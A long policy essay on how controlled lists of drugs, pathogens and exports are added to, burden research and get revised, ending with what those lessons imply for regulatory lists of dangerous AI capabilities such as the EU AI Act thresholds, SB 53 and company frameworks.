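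Demand for a successor depends on what buyers want from the banned drug. Someone dependent on opioids needs an opioid to avoid withdrawal, and almost any will do, so banning one leaves strong demand for another. Someone who took mephedrone at parties could return to ecstasy or stay sober. People who specifically want mephedrone may keep buying it illegally, which reduces demand for a successor. *The Dynamic Environment of Crypto Markets* makes the related point that only new drugs with enough demand move to online black markets after a ban.

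But buyers don't always choose which drug they get. Sellers have put nitazenes in fake tranquillisers, whose buyers aren't looking for an opioid. The economist Peter Reuter told Undark that there was little apparent demand for fentanyl at first either. When people can't tell what they are buying, the cheapest drug for the seller can take over a market even if buyers don't want it.

A class ban affects which drugs replace the banned ones as well as how quickly they appear. Small changes to the old molecule no longer get around the ban, so chemists have to find a different chemical family. That is usually harder, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes much of the fall in new drugs reported in Europe to changes in the law. But once a good alternative is known, it can reach the market soon after a ban, as Cumyl-PEGACLONE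 did in Germany.

Whether a class ban pushes the market towards more dangerous drugs depends on which drugs the class leaves out. After China controlled synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, the cannabinoids not covered sold poorly, at least at first. After it controlled fentanyls as a class in 2019, chemists could turn to nitazenes, whose recipes had been in the scientific literature since the 1950s. Officials drafting a class entry could therefore search old research for unlisted drugs with the same effect, and prepare laboratories and hospitals for the most dangerous ones before the ban begins.

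## What listing costs legitimate research

Laboratories and hospitals need samples of a new drug to learn how to detect it and treat people who have taken it. Once the drug is in Schedule I, anyone who works with it must register with the DEA. For example, the rule that permanently listed CUMYL-PEGACLONE in May 2026 applies to people who use it in research, teaching or chemical analysis as well as to dealers, according to the Federal Register.

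### What a researcher must do

A scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug needs approval from her institution and the DEA, and often from her state. She sends the DEA a protocol describing the study, the drug and the amount she needs. HHS judges her qualifications and the merits of the study, and the DEA can inspect her laboratory. Once approved, she must follow the Schedule I rules on storage and records. The approval covers particular drugs and projects, so a new project can require a new protocol.

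Rush (2026), a lawyer who wrote to the DEA for two opioid researchers, adds that a laboratory may have to revise its contracts and its arrangements for obtaining samples. He argues that the delays can lead it to lose staff, grants and collaborators. If only a few groups study a drug, these losses could stop the work even though it remains legal.

A listing also applies to samples that laboratories already have. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns that scientists who hold fentanyl-related substances without a registration are breaking the law, even if they made the substances before the law changed. A chemist with a few milligrams left over from an old project must register or get rid of them.

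### What approval rates leave out

The DEA rarely seems to refuse applications to do Schedule I research. GAO reported in 2021 that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who had applied to study fentanyl-related substances since 2018. But researchers described several obstacles to Schedule I work, including the time it took to get approval.

The approval rate doesn't show how many scientists decided not to apply. Suppose 50 groups want to study a drug and 22 give up when they see the requirements. The DEA could approve every application it receives, and 44% of the research would still be lost. But most fentanyl-related substances may interest very few scientists, in which case 28 applicants could be nearly everyone who wanted to study them. Researchers could test this better by counting how many laboratories that were already using a drug continued after officials listed it, and comparing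 them with laboratories using a similar unlisted drug.

The dispute over DOI, the psychedelic the DEA proposed to list in 2023, suggests how much research a listing can affect. According to Psychedelics Today's *Robert Rush* (2026), more than 1,200 published papers rely on DOI, now a standard tool for studying serotonin. Rush, who took part in the challenge, says the DEA argued at the hearing that harm to research was irrelevant to scheduling. He says the judge ruled for the agency.

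The statute gives the DEA some support, because its eight factors include what scientists know about a drug but not whether listing it would hinder further research. By contrast, since 2018 the Agriculture Department has had to consider harm to research when deciding which pathogens to list.

Listing can also affect drugs that companies are developing as medicines. *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (2026), from the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy, objects to a proposal that would cover a psychedelic for postpartum depression. The FDA gives Breakthrough Therapy status to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. The status is a reason to make the remaining trials easy to run, though it doesn't establish that the drug works.

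### The HALT Act's research provisions

The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 changed the research rules in several ways. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) points out that these changes help scientists who study any Schedule I drug, not just fentanyls.

| Situation | What the Act allows | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A scientist registered for Schedule I or II research plans a new study | She can start 30 days after sending the DEA a notice | The study has federal health, defence or veterans' funding, or the FDA has cleared the drug for clinical trials |
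| A scientist without a registration plans such a study | The DEA must register her or begin proceedings to refuse within 45 days | The same |
| The DEA lists a drug during a study | The study can continue | She is already registered for Schedule I research and applies within 90 days |
| Colleagues want to join the work | They can share her registration | She takes responsibility for them, and the DEA doesn't object within 30 days |
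| An institution has several research sites | One registration can cover them | All are in the same city or county |
| The study needs a small amount of the drug | A registered researcher can make it without a manufacturer's registration | She tells the DEA what she will make and how much |

A scientist who adds a second drug from the same schedule also no longer needs a new inspection, although the DEA can still carry one out.

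A chemist with a charity grant who is doing laboratory work long before any clinical trial can't use the 30-day route and must still submit a full protocol. An opioid researcher who is registered only for Schedule II drugs such as morphine can't use the right to continue a study, so she would have to stop work until she had permission to handle the newly listed drug.

Congress told the Attorney General to issue rules implementing the Act within six months, and allowed the rules to take effect before the public had commented. The Justice Department missed the deadline of 16 January 2026. Three senators asked the department for a timetable in a letter reproduced in *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, from the Office of Senator Heinrich. In July, SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* reported that researchers still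 had no guidance. The DEA published no implementing rule between that report and 4 December.

Researchers don't legally have to wait for the rules, because the Act's changes apply from the day it became law. But BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that the DEA hasn't told them how or where to send the new notices. One researcher quoted in SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* sent a notice anyway, along with an ordinary application as a precaution. The notice got no reply, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law.

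That is only one case, but the precaution was sensible. Under the Act, a registered scientist can start if the DEA has not responded to her notice within 30 days. But if the DEA later decides that the notice was defective, she may have been holding a Schedule I drug illegally.

### SR-17018

SR-17018 is an experimental opioid that Laura Bohn, Thomas Bannister and Cullen Schmid invented with funding from the National Institute on Drug Abuse. They were looking for a painkiller that slowed breathing less than morphine does. In August 2026 the DEA put SR-17018 in Schedule I by emergency order.

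Rush describes the research in the letter he sent the DEA for Bohn and Bannister. In a 2017 study, the margin between doses that relieved pain and doses that slowed breathing was 5 to 20 times wider than for morphine or fentanyl. In another study, SR-17018 prevented withdrawal in mice that had become tolerant to morphine. In later work, however, larger doses did slow breathing, and one study found signs that the drug could be addictive. Rush acknowledges that no research has established that SR-17018 is safe or effective in people.

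Some people are taking SR-17018 anyway. In November 2025 the National Drug Early Warning System, which is also publicly funded, reported online discussions by people using it to stop taking fentanyl, heroin or methadone. They said it caused little euphoria.

The DEA gave notice on 1 July 2026 that it would list SR-17018 and three related opioids. Rush's letter breaks down the forensic laboratory reports the agency cited.

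| Drug | Reports | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cychlorphine | 225 | 19 |
| Spirochlorphine | 36 | 6 |
| SR-17018 | 2 | 2 |
| 5,6-dichloro brorphine | 2 | 2 |

The DEA had a strong case for scheduling the four opioids as a group. CED Clinic's *DEA Moves to Schedule Four Emerging Synthetic Opioids* summarises it as clandestine sales, people taking the drugs without knowing it, a risk to breathing and dozens of deaths. But according to Rush, all 49 deaths in the notice and the one published non-fatal overdose involved cychlorphine.

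For SR-17018 itself, the DEA also cited samples from the West Coast and online posts about using the drug to lower opioid tolerance. Rush objects that the agency presented this as a way to get a stronger high later, even though many of the people posting wanted to stop using opioids. The DEA's concern is still reasonable, because someone who lowers his tolerance for any reason can die from a dose of fentanyl that he used to survive.

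Bohn and Bannister argued that the law requires an imminent hazard from the particular substance, so deaths from cychlorphine can't justify listing SR-17018. They asked the DEA to drop it from the order, or to wait at least 180 days while health officials examined it separately. They also warned that without SR-17018 some people might go back to fentanyl or nitazenes. Both scientists disclosed in the letter that they have a financial interest in the patent.

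They seem right that the evidence on SR-17018 was thin. Two reports and no known deaths hardly show an imminent hazard, even if some laboratories lacked the reference standard to identify the compound. The DEA could reply that sellers would have switched to SR-17018 if the agency had listed only the other three. That is plausible, but it is a prediction, like the case against MGM-16.

Students for Sensible Drug Policy reported that the order took effect on 27 August despite the objections. In an interview recorded on 21 September, Rush told Psychedelics Today that he and his clients were challenging it. Because the law bars direct review of temporary orders, his July letter had raised constitutional arguments, including that the listing might take the inventors' patent rights without compensation. The DEA had published no change to the order by 4 December.

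The HALT Act should limit the damage to this research. A scientist already registered for Schedule I work could continue if she applied by 25 November. One registered only for Schedule II could use the 30-day notice if she had federal funding, as Bohn and Bannister do. In principle, the order should interrupt established, federally funded laboratories for about a month at most, though some may stop for longer without guidance from the DEA. The order is a bigger obstacle for privately funded groups and for scientists who want to exchange samples with colleagues abroad, since the Act left the import and export rules unchanged.

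### Pathogen research after 2002

The burden of listing on research is better documented for pathogens. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the rules. Its control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and isn't on the select agent list.

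They found that the cost per paper, measured by the US research funding awarded, rose roughly two- to fivefold. More authors also left the field and were replaced by others, an increase that did not occur in *Klebsiella* research.

The new rules probably don't account for the whole increase in cost. The government greatly expanded biodefence funding after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some of that money went to new laboratories and vaccine development, which produce fewer papers than basic research. New teams also take several years to publish. But the rules did cause some of the building costs, because they required more secure laboratories.

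The same study also found that the field grew despite the rules. After 2002, the number of papers and authors rose, newcomers joined at a faster rate, and more organisations worked together. The research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. Generous funding may have hidden the harm, in which case the same rules could do more damage to a field with less money.

The effect on foreign collaboration was mixed. American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with colleagues abroad, but fewer on anthrax when the work didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The drop is surprising because the rules should have affected this research least. Some scientists may have avoided foreign partners even where the law did not require it.

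Some laboratories destroyed their samples, a problem the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale described in *Destruction of microbial collections in response to select agent and toxin list regulations* (2010). The best-known loss came before the new laws, when Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection over security concerns in October 2001, shortly after the first attacks. Old strains can be impossible to replace, and investigators may need them to trace the source of an outbreak. A publication count would miss most of this harm, since nobody knows which studies scientists would have done with the lost samples.

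### Ways to reduce the burden

One remedy is to exempt small quantities. The select agent rules already do this for toxins, and the DEA exempts some chemical preparations that laboratories use. For a new drug, though, officials would have to choose a limit before they knew its potency. Ten milligrams can be a single dose of one drug and a hundred doses of another. The approach doesn't work for live pathogens, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a tiny sample.

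Lighter registration suits both drugs and pathogens better, because officials still know who holds them, but it requires an agency that replies to researchers. Congress could make the HALT Act's notice route more useful by extending it to privately funded research and requiring the DEA to acknowledge each notice within a few days. A scientist could use that acknowledgment to show a supplier or a police officer that she had followed the procedure.

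A third possibility is to ban sales for human consumption but let laboratories possess the drug. The UK's 2016 Act and the US Analogue Act both work roughly this way, and Wassenaar members did something similar for software when they exempted private reports of security flaws but kept the controls on spyware. Rush's letter suggests controls on commercial distribution as an alternative for SR-17018. But dealers can pretend to supply laboratories, as the sellers of diphenidine did when they called it a "research chemical", so suppliers would need to check that their customers were real laboratories. Possession of dangerous pathogens has to stay controlled too, because an accident or a theft can start an outbreak without any sale.

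For a newly discovered drug, this separation seems the best of the three. It would let officials act against sellers quickly while scientists found out how dangerous the drug was. The DEA's emergency power doesn't allow this, so Congress would have to create a temporary category with lighter rules for laboratories.

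## Taking items off the list

A listing burdens laboratories for as long as it lasts, but officials have little reason to remove one. If someone uses a delisted pathogen in an attack, legislators will want to know who made the decision to remove it. Few people will ever blame officials for keeping a harmless pathogen on the list, even if nobody develops a vaccine as a result.

Some of this caution is sensible. In 2018 Congress took hemp, defined as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight, off the federal drug schedules. The law was meant to help farmers, but a five-gram gummy can contain 15 milligrams of THC, more than a usual dose, and still be within the 0.3% limit. Manufacturers were soon selling intoxicating sweets as hemp. In November 2025 Congress voted to narrow the definition.

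Officials can relax a control in four ways, and delisting in the strict sense is only one of them.

| Method | What officials must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by decision | Find that the item no longer belongs on the list | *Brucella* bacteria, 2025 |
| Expiry by default | Nothing | A temporary drug order that the DEA doesn't renew |
| Higher threshold | Choose a new number | Computer exports, 1995 to 2002 |
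| Lighter class | Find that weaker controls are enough | Medical marijuana, 2026 |

### Nine years to remove *Brucella*

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch from infected animals or unpasteurised milk. Antibiotics treat it, and it rarely kills people. In January 2016, HHS proposed taking three *Brucella* species off the select agent list, but it dropped the idea a year later. The agencies raised it again in March 2020, made a formal proposal in January 2024 and removed all three in January 2025, along with African horse sickness virus and a mould-like organism that attacks maize and sugar cane.

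APHIS concluded that *Brucella abortus*, the species that mainly infects cattle, would make a poor weapon because an attacker would need a high concentration of it, modern farms limit its spread, and a vaccine exists. The listing also hindered control of the disease. The rules effectively prevented vaccine trials that mixed vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones. Few couriers would carry samples, so shipping cost too much for many laboratories, which then shared less material.

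Fifty-five comments on the 2024 proposal supported removing at least one of the three species, and two opposed removal. One opponent thought the disease was invented to justify killing bison. The other wanted to wait for a better vaccine, and described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed to *B. abortus* and several died. APHIS replied that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and deaths are rare.

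The objection to removing African horse sickness virus was better. The commenter pointed out that the United States has no vaccine of its own, and that identifying the strain and buying a matching vaccine abroad could take months. APHIS answered that it has emergency plans, but those don't shorten the wait. Its stronger argument was that an attacker would struggle to start an outbreak with a virus that needs insects to spread.

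The bacteria are still regulated. Laboratories need a permit to move them, official guidance recommends high-containment facilities, and vets must report outbreaks. These safeguards made removal fairly safe, and most of them predate the 2016 proposal, so the nine-year wait probably added little security.

APHIS cites the fungus that causes valley fever, which the agencies took off the list in 2012, as evidence that delisting helps research. It reports that scientists have since done more studies and that doctors know the disease better. But valley fever was also becoming more common in California, which would have attracted researchers anyway.

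### Petitions to the DEA

Any interested party can petition the DEA to remove a drug from the schedules or move it to a less restrictive one. If the agency takes up the petition, it follows the same procedure it uses to add a drug. Congress can bypass this process and change a drug's status by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* surveys cases in which it has done so.

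The procedure can work quickly. Naloxegol treats constipation caused by opioid painkillers. Manufacturers can make it from an opium alkaloid, so it fell into Schedule II automatically, even though it blocks opioid receptors and barely enters the brain. Its developer petitioned for removal in 2012. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014. The DEA proposed removing it from the schedule the next month and issued the final rule in January 2015.

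Almost everything favoured taking naloxegol off the list. Clinical trials had already produced the evidence, a company stood to profit, and no official had to admit a mistake, because nobody had decided that this particular molecule was dangerous.

Marijuana had none of these advantages. NORML, a group that campaigns to legalise it, petitioned for a less restrictive schedule in 1972. A DEA judge recommended moving it to Schedule II in 1988, but the agency's head refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1994.

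Even a narrow exception can take years. GAO found that the DEA had taken almost five years over one request for a religious exemption from the drug laws and almost eight over another. GAO recommended that the DEA give applicants a timetable.

### Marijuana's split status

Marijuana doesn't belong in Schedule I if it has a "currently accepted medical use". The Controlled Substances Act doesn't define that phrase, as Kreit (2026) points out in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*. From 1992 the DEA used a five-part test that generally required something close to FDA approval. In 2023 HHS adopted an easier two-part test, which a drug passes if licensed practitioners in state programmes widely use it and credible science supports at least one of those uses. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year* (2026), Justice Department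 lawyers sided with HHS in April 2024 and called the DEA's test impermissibly narrow.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | President Biden asks for a review of marijuana's status |
| August 2023 | HHS recommends Schedule III, which includes ketamine |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department proposes the change |
| January 2025 | A DEA judge suspends the hearing before any testimony |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders officials to finish the process |
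| April 2026 | The Justice Department moves some medical marijuana to Schedule III |
| June 2026 | A new hearing begins on the rest |
| September 2026 | The judge pauses the case over a GAO report |
| November 2026 | The parties file their final briefs |

The April order covers FDA-approved products and marijuana sold under a state medical licence. The Justice Department (2026) based the order on its power to reschedule drugs to carry out a UN drug treaty, so it could act before the hearing. The same plant can therefore be in Schedule III in a medical dispensary and in Schedule I in a recreational shop.

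The DEA had begun approving more than 900 dispensaries by late October, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*. A drug moved to a lighter schedule is still subject to rules. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that these rules suit a pharmaceutical drug but not cannabis.

The hearing on all other marijuana produced eleven days of transcripts. The September pause came after GAO found gaps in the agencies' written scheduling policies. The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) stresses that the FDA told the auditors it never meant its two-part test to be the standard. By contrast, Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, notes that the DEA had agreed with HHS in all 84 cases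 that reached a final decision. That figure may overstate how often the agencies agree, because it leaves out cases that never reached a decision, which a serious disagreement could have stalled.

The judge, Derek Julius, refused to reopen the hearing but admitted the GAO report and accepted further briefs until 5 November, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Opponents argue that the procedural gaps are fatal to the proposal, while the DEA says they don't affect it (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Julius's recommendation was still pending after the final briefs. Once he makes it, the DEA will have to issue a rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

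So a change that presidents of both parties supported remains unfinished after more than four years, and it would only move marijuana to a less restrictive schedule. Part of the delay comes from the hearing, which lets opponents of looser controls object, just as DOI's defenders could when the DEA tried to list that drug.

### A harmless molecule in the fentanyl class

The HALT Fentanyl Act didn't include a faster removal process, so a scientist who discovers an inactive member of the class has to use the ordinary petition process. *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FDA officials told GAO the class could contain nearly 24 million chemicals. Hardly any of them has a company backing it, as naloxegol did, and nobody has a reason to pay for a petition to remove a molecule with no effect and no market.

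In 2021 the Biden administration asked Congress to control fentanyl-related substances permanently as a class, but to give HHS a shorter process for removing or rescheduling members without a high potential for abuse. Courts could then have reduced the sentences of people convicted over those substances. The Save Americans from the Fentanyl Emergency Act, a House bill, took a similar approach. Senator Cory Booker's TEST Act would instead have kept the class control temporary while the government tested the substances and removed harmless ones.

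The House bill would have helped only after somebody produced evidence. Booker's bill dealt with that problem by making the government do the tests. No government could test 24 million chemicals, but it could test the few dozen that police have seized, which are the ones most likely to put someone in prison. Congress could have combined the two bills by requiring tests of seized substances and quick removal of any that researchers show to be inactive.

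### Encryption and fast computers

Export officials have relaxed controls more often, partly because they could see the controls failing. In the mid-1990s American companies could freely export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Foreign buyers had good reason to want longer keys, and they could get them from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

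In January 2000 the United States began letting companies export encryption with keys of any length to most non-government buyers, once the product had undergone a technical review. Programmers could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Encryption stayed on the control list, but the exceptions covered most ordinary sales.

The old export limits on encryption still weakened security fifteen years after officials relaxed them, because some software written to comply with them had never been updated. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys that companies had built in for export in the 1990s. An attacker could trick some browsers into using one of these keys and then break it.

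Export controls on computers needed more frequent changes. The United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export machines above a set limit. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
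| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 16 months on average, but it did not change for almost four years. By 1999 Apple was advertising the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by pointing out that export rules treated it as a supercomputer. Congress had also slowed increases with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect. If computers were improving as fast as the limit rose, they became about 30% faster during each wait. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

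Raising a performance limit is politically easier than removing an entry, because officials don't have to call anything safe. They only have to show that the old limit covers machines anyone can buy, and they can still control the fastest ones. Raising the limit can also become too easy. In 2000, GAO complained that officials had not properly assessed what foreign militaries could do with the faster computers. Buyers could also link several slower machines together, so some control had already been lost whatever the limit was.

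### Should entries expire automatically?

An expiry date reverses officials' incentives. If they do nothing, the control ends, and they may be blamed for whatever follows. That pressure probably helped the DEA finish its permanent listing of CUMYL-PEGACLONE. But a needed control could also end because officials were busy with something else.

How serious that danger is depends on the entries that officials don't get round to reviewing. Suppose a share p of them are mistaken or obsolete. Let K be the harm from keeping a bad entry for another term, and L the harm from losing a good one. Expiry then does less harm than permanence if:

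p × K > (1 − p) × L

If a tenth of the unreviewed entries are bad, removing every unreviewed entry is worthwhile only if keeping a bad one does more than nine times as much harm as losing a good one. That is implausible for a list that includes anthrax. Removal is easier to justify for emergency drug listings, where officials have acted on thin evidence and the share of bad entries may be much higher.

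The United States has let one list lapse by accident. From 2007, sites that held more than set amounts of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to protect them against theft and attack, under a law that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick Senate vote and the law expired. Inspectors could no longer enforce the rules, and the government stopped checking workers at these sites against its terrorist watchlist. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme. No known attack has resulted, but such attacks were very rare before the lapse too, so this is weak evidence about whether the controls were needed.

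More often, governments extend controls that would otherwise lapse. The main US export control statute expired in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its rules in force until Congress replaced it in 2018. Congress extended the fentanyl order ten times. Such renewals avoid a gap, but they can happen without anyone checking whether each entry still belongs on the list.

A missed deadline would do less damage if the item moved to a lighter class instead of coming off the list. For example, a drug whose emergency order ran out could stay banned from sale while the rules for laboratories eased. Officials would still have a reason to finish their review, and dealers would gain nothing from a delay.

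## What carries over to lists of AI capabilities

A list of dangerous AI capabilities needs different entries from a list of drugs, because police can't seize a capability or send it to a laboratory. Officials could list the capability itself, a score on a test meant to measure it, or the amount of computation that usually produces it.

| Entry | Example | How officials could check it | Main weakness |
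| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Substantial help with making a pathogen | Compare how people do on related, harmless tasks with and without the model | Experts can disagree about what is substantial |
| Test score | More than 80% on a set of virology questions | Run the test | A model that answers questions well may not be much help in a laboratory |
| Size | More than 10^25 operations of computation in training | Inspect the developer's records | Smaller models can become just as capable |

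### The lists that exist in 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

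Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, they must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of the model. They must also look for other serious risks. The code leaves most of the thresholds to developers, who define measurable levels of capability for each of the four risks and decide which safeguards each level requires.

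California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The law counts only incidents with certain causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

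These laws are more like the registration of pathogen laboratories than the scheduling of drugs, since none of them makes it a crime to possess a capable model. The United States adopted something closer to a controlled list in January 2025, when the Commerce Department added the weights of the largest closed models to its export list. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

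Developers also keep their own lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

| List | What it covers | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, or with equivalent capabilities | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks and any others a developer finds | The Commission; developers reassess their own plans at least every 12 months |
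| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same models as SB 53 | The legislature |
| OpenAI's framework | Three categories of capability | OpenAI |

### The EU's ageing threshold

The EU has a fast procedure for revising its threshold, but officials have been slow to use it. The figure of 10^25 dates from 2023. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says the threshold should change as hardware and algorithms improve, and capability tests should supplement it.

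By July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal Commission note made the review a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that year, but the threshold in force in late July was unchanged. As in American drug scheduling, most of the time passed before anyone began the formal procedure.

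The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They also recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the model evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026. If the threshold stays where it is, those staff could spend much of their time on models well behind the most advanced ones.

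### Persuasion comes off one list

Companies can revise their lists much faster. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the company dropped the category in April 2025. Under its new criteria, a tracked risk had to be measurable, severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other things. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

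The evidence from 2026 makes OpenAI's decision look worse, though not clearly wrong. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

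The capability is therefore real and measurable, at least when people know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Neither experiment found harm on the scale OpenAI requires (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI can still defend the removal under its own criteria, but it chose those criteria and needed nobody's consent to act. Removing *Brucella* from the select agent list, by contrast, took nine years.

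The EU's code still includes manipulation, which limited the effect of the removal. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has set out how its practices match the code. A list that a company doesn't control can keep a hazard under review after the company has dropped it from its own.

### An early attempt to learn from pathogens

Anderson-Samways and Acharya drew lessons for AI from the select agent programme in 2023, when governments had hardly begun to regulate the most advanced models. They were most impressed that the programme controls research as well as the finished product. Governments could likewise require a licence to train the riskiest models, since someone could steal a model before its release.

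They also report that the programme received 113 requests about potentially restricted work from 2014 to 2021. Only 20 met the definition, and officials refused 8 of those. This suggests that a regulator can block particular experiments without stopping a whole field, although nobody knows how many scientists never asked.

Their main criticism is that fixed lists work badly for risks that are extreme, uncertain or changing quickly, and they think AI risks are all three. They would combine a list of known dangers with an assessment of each model. If nobody could assess a model's risks well enough, they suggest slowing or pausing development. They also propose a database of warning signs, such as unusual training data, that preceded dangerous behaviour in earlier models.

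The two researchers acknowledge that some of these lessons come from general arguments about regulation rather than from the programme's record. Its success with pathogen laboratories is weak evidence that officials could assess a new kind of model. The researchers also chose the programme partly by intuition. A follow-up paper, *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), tried to choose more systematically by scoring US agencies on five measures, including their expertise and their record of fining large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest by a wide margin, and several financial regulators also ranked highly. Some of the measures count words in regulations, so the scores identify agencies worth studying rather than agencies that succeeded.

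### Speed

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The rise took 14 months, which is shorter than the two-year review cycle that US law requires for select agents, and the latest of those reviews took 58 months.

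If officials had set a limit of 50% on Tier 4 in July 2025, the entry would have covered no model at first. By their next review, the leading models would have been far above the limit, and the test could no longer have distinguished between them.

Dangerous AI capabilities may rise more slowly than mathematical ability, which is not a hazard in itself. Someone making a pathogen, for example, still needs materials and laboratory skill. But officials can't assume that a hazard will develop slowly just because the last one did.

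A better approach is to review a list whenever a new model appears. The EU's code partly takes this approach by requiring developers to run quick tests at set points during training and to reassess their plans when a model's capabilities change materially.

### Thresholds age in two directions

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C now, its cost after t years is:

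C / 13^t

At that rate, the cost halves about every three months. A task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years. By comparison, the old US export limit on computer speed doubled about every 16 months. If officials had to wait 180 days to change an entry, as they once did with that limit, the cost of an AI task could fall by a factor of about 3.5 while they waited.

The estimate concerns the cost of running models, so officials can't use it to calculate a new limit on training. It is more useful for judging who could misuse a capability. Misuse that only a well-funded group can afford when officials write an entry may be affordable for individuals by the time the entry takes effect.

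As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass a size threshold, while better methods let smaller models do dangerous things below it. A developer can also use less computation in training and more when the model answers a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the computation used to answer.

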